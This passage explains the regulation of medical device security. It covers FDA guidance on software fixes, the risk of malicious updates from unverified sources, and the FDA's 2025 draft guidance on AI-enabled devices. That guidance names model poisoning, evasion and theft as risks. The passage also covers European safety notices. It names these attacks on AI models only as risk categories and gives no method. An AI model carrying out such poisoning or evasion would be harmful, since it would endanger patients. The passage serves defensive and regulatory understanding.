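As Ngabonziza and colleagues explain, FDA guidance from 2017 allows manufacturers to fix a weakness without seeking new approval as long as the fix doesn't change the device's basic function, so the approval process can't explain every delay. But many devices don't verify where updates come from, so an attacker who broke into the manufacturer's server could use an update to install malicious software.

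The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Mitra and colleagues report that the guidance lists poisoning, evasion, and theft of models or the data used to build them among the risks, along with bias and declining performance caused by an attacker. These risks extend beyond password and network security, since a poisoned model can run on a secure server.

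The guidance consists of recommendations, and manufacturers will find some of the risks easier to assess than others. A company can test its own model against forged inputs, but it can't test every glucose meter, phone and camera that customers might connect, and new weaknesses may appear in those devices after the model is on sale. The company could limit the equipment that its product accepts, or treat every outside reading as possibly false and require a second measurement before a dangerous decision.

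In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to issue public notices when they correct a safety problem. Ren and colleagues searched the notices published by 18 countries and found 179 that concerned 39 of the 903 products they studied. Twenty-five of the products had a record only in the European data, so the notices can reveal problems missing from US reports. Like the US reports, they depend on someone noticing that a device has gone wrong.
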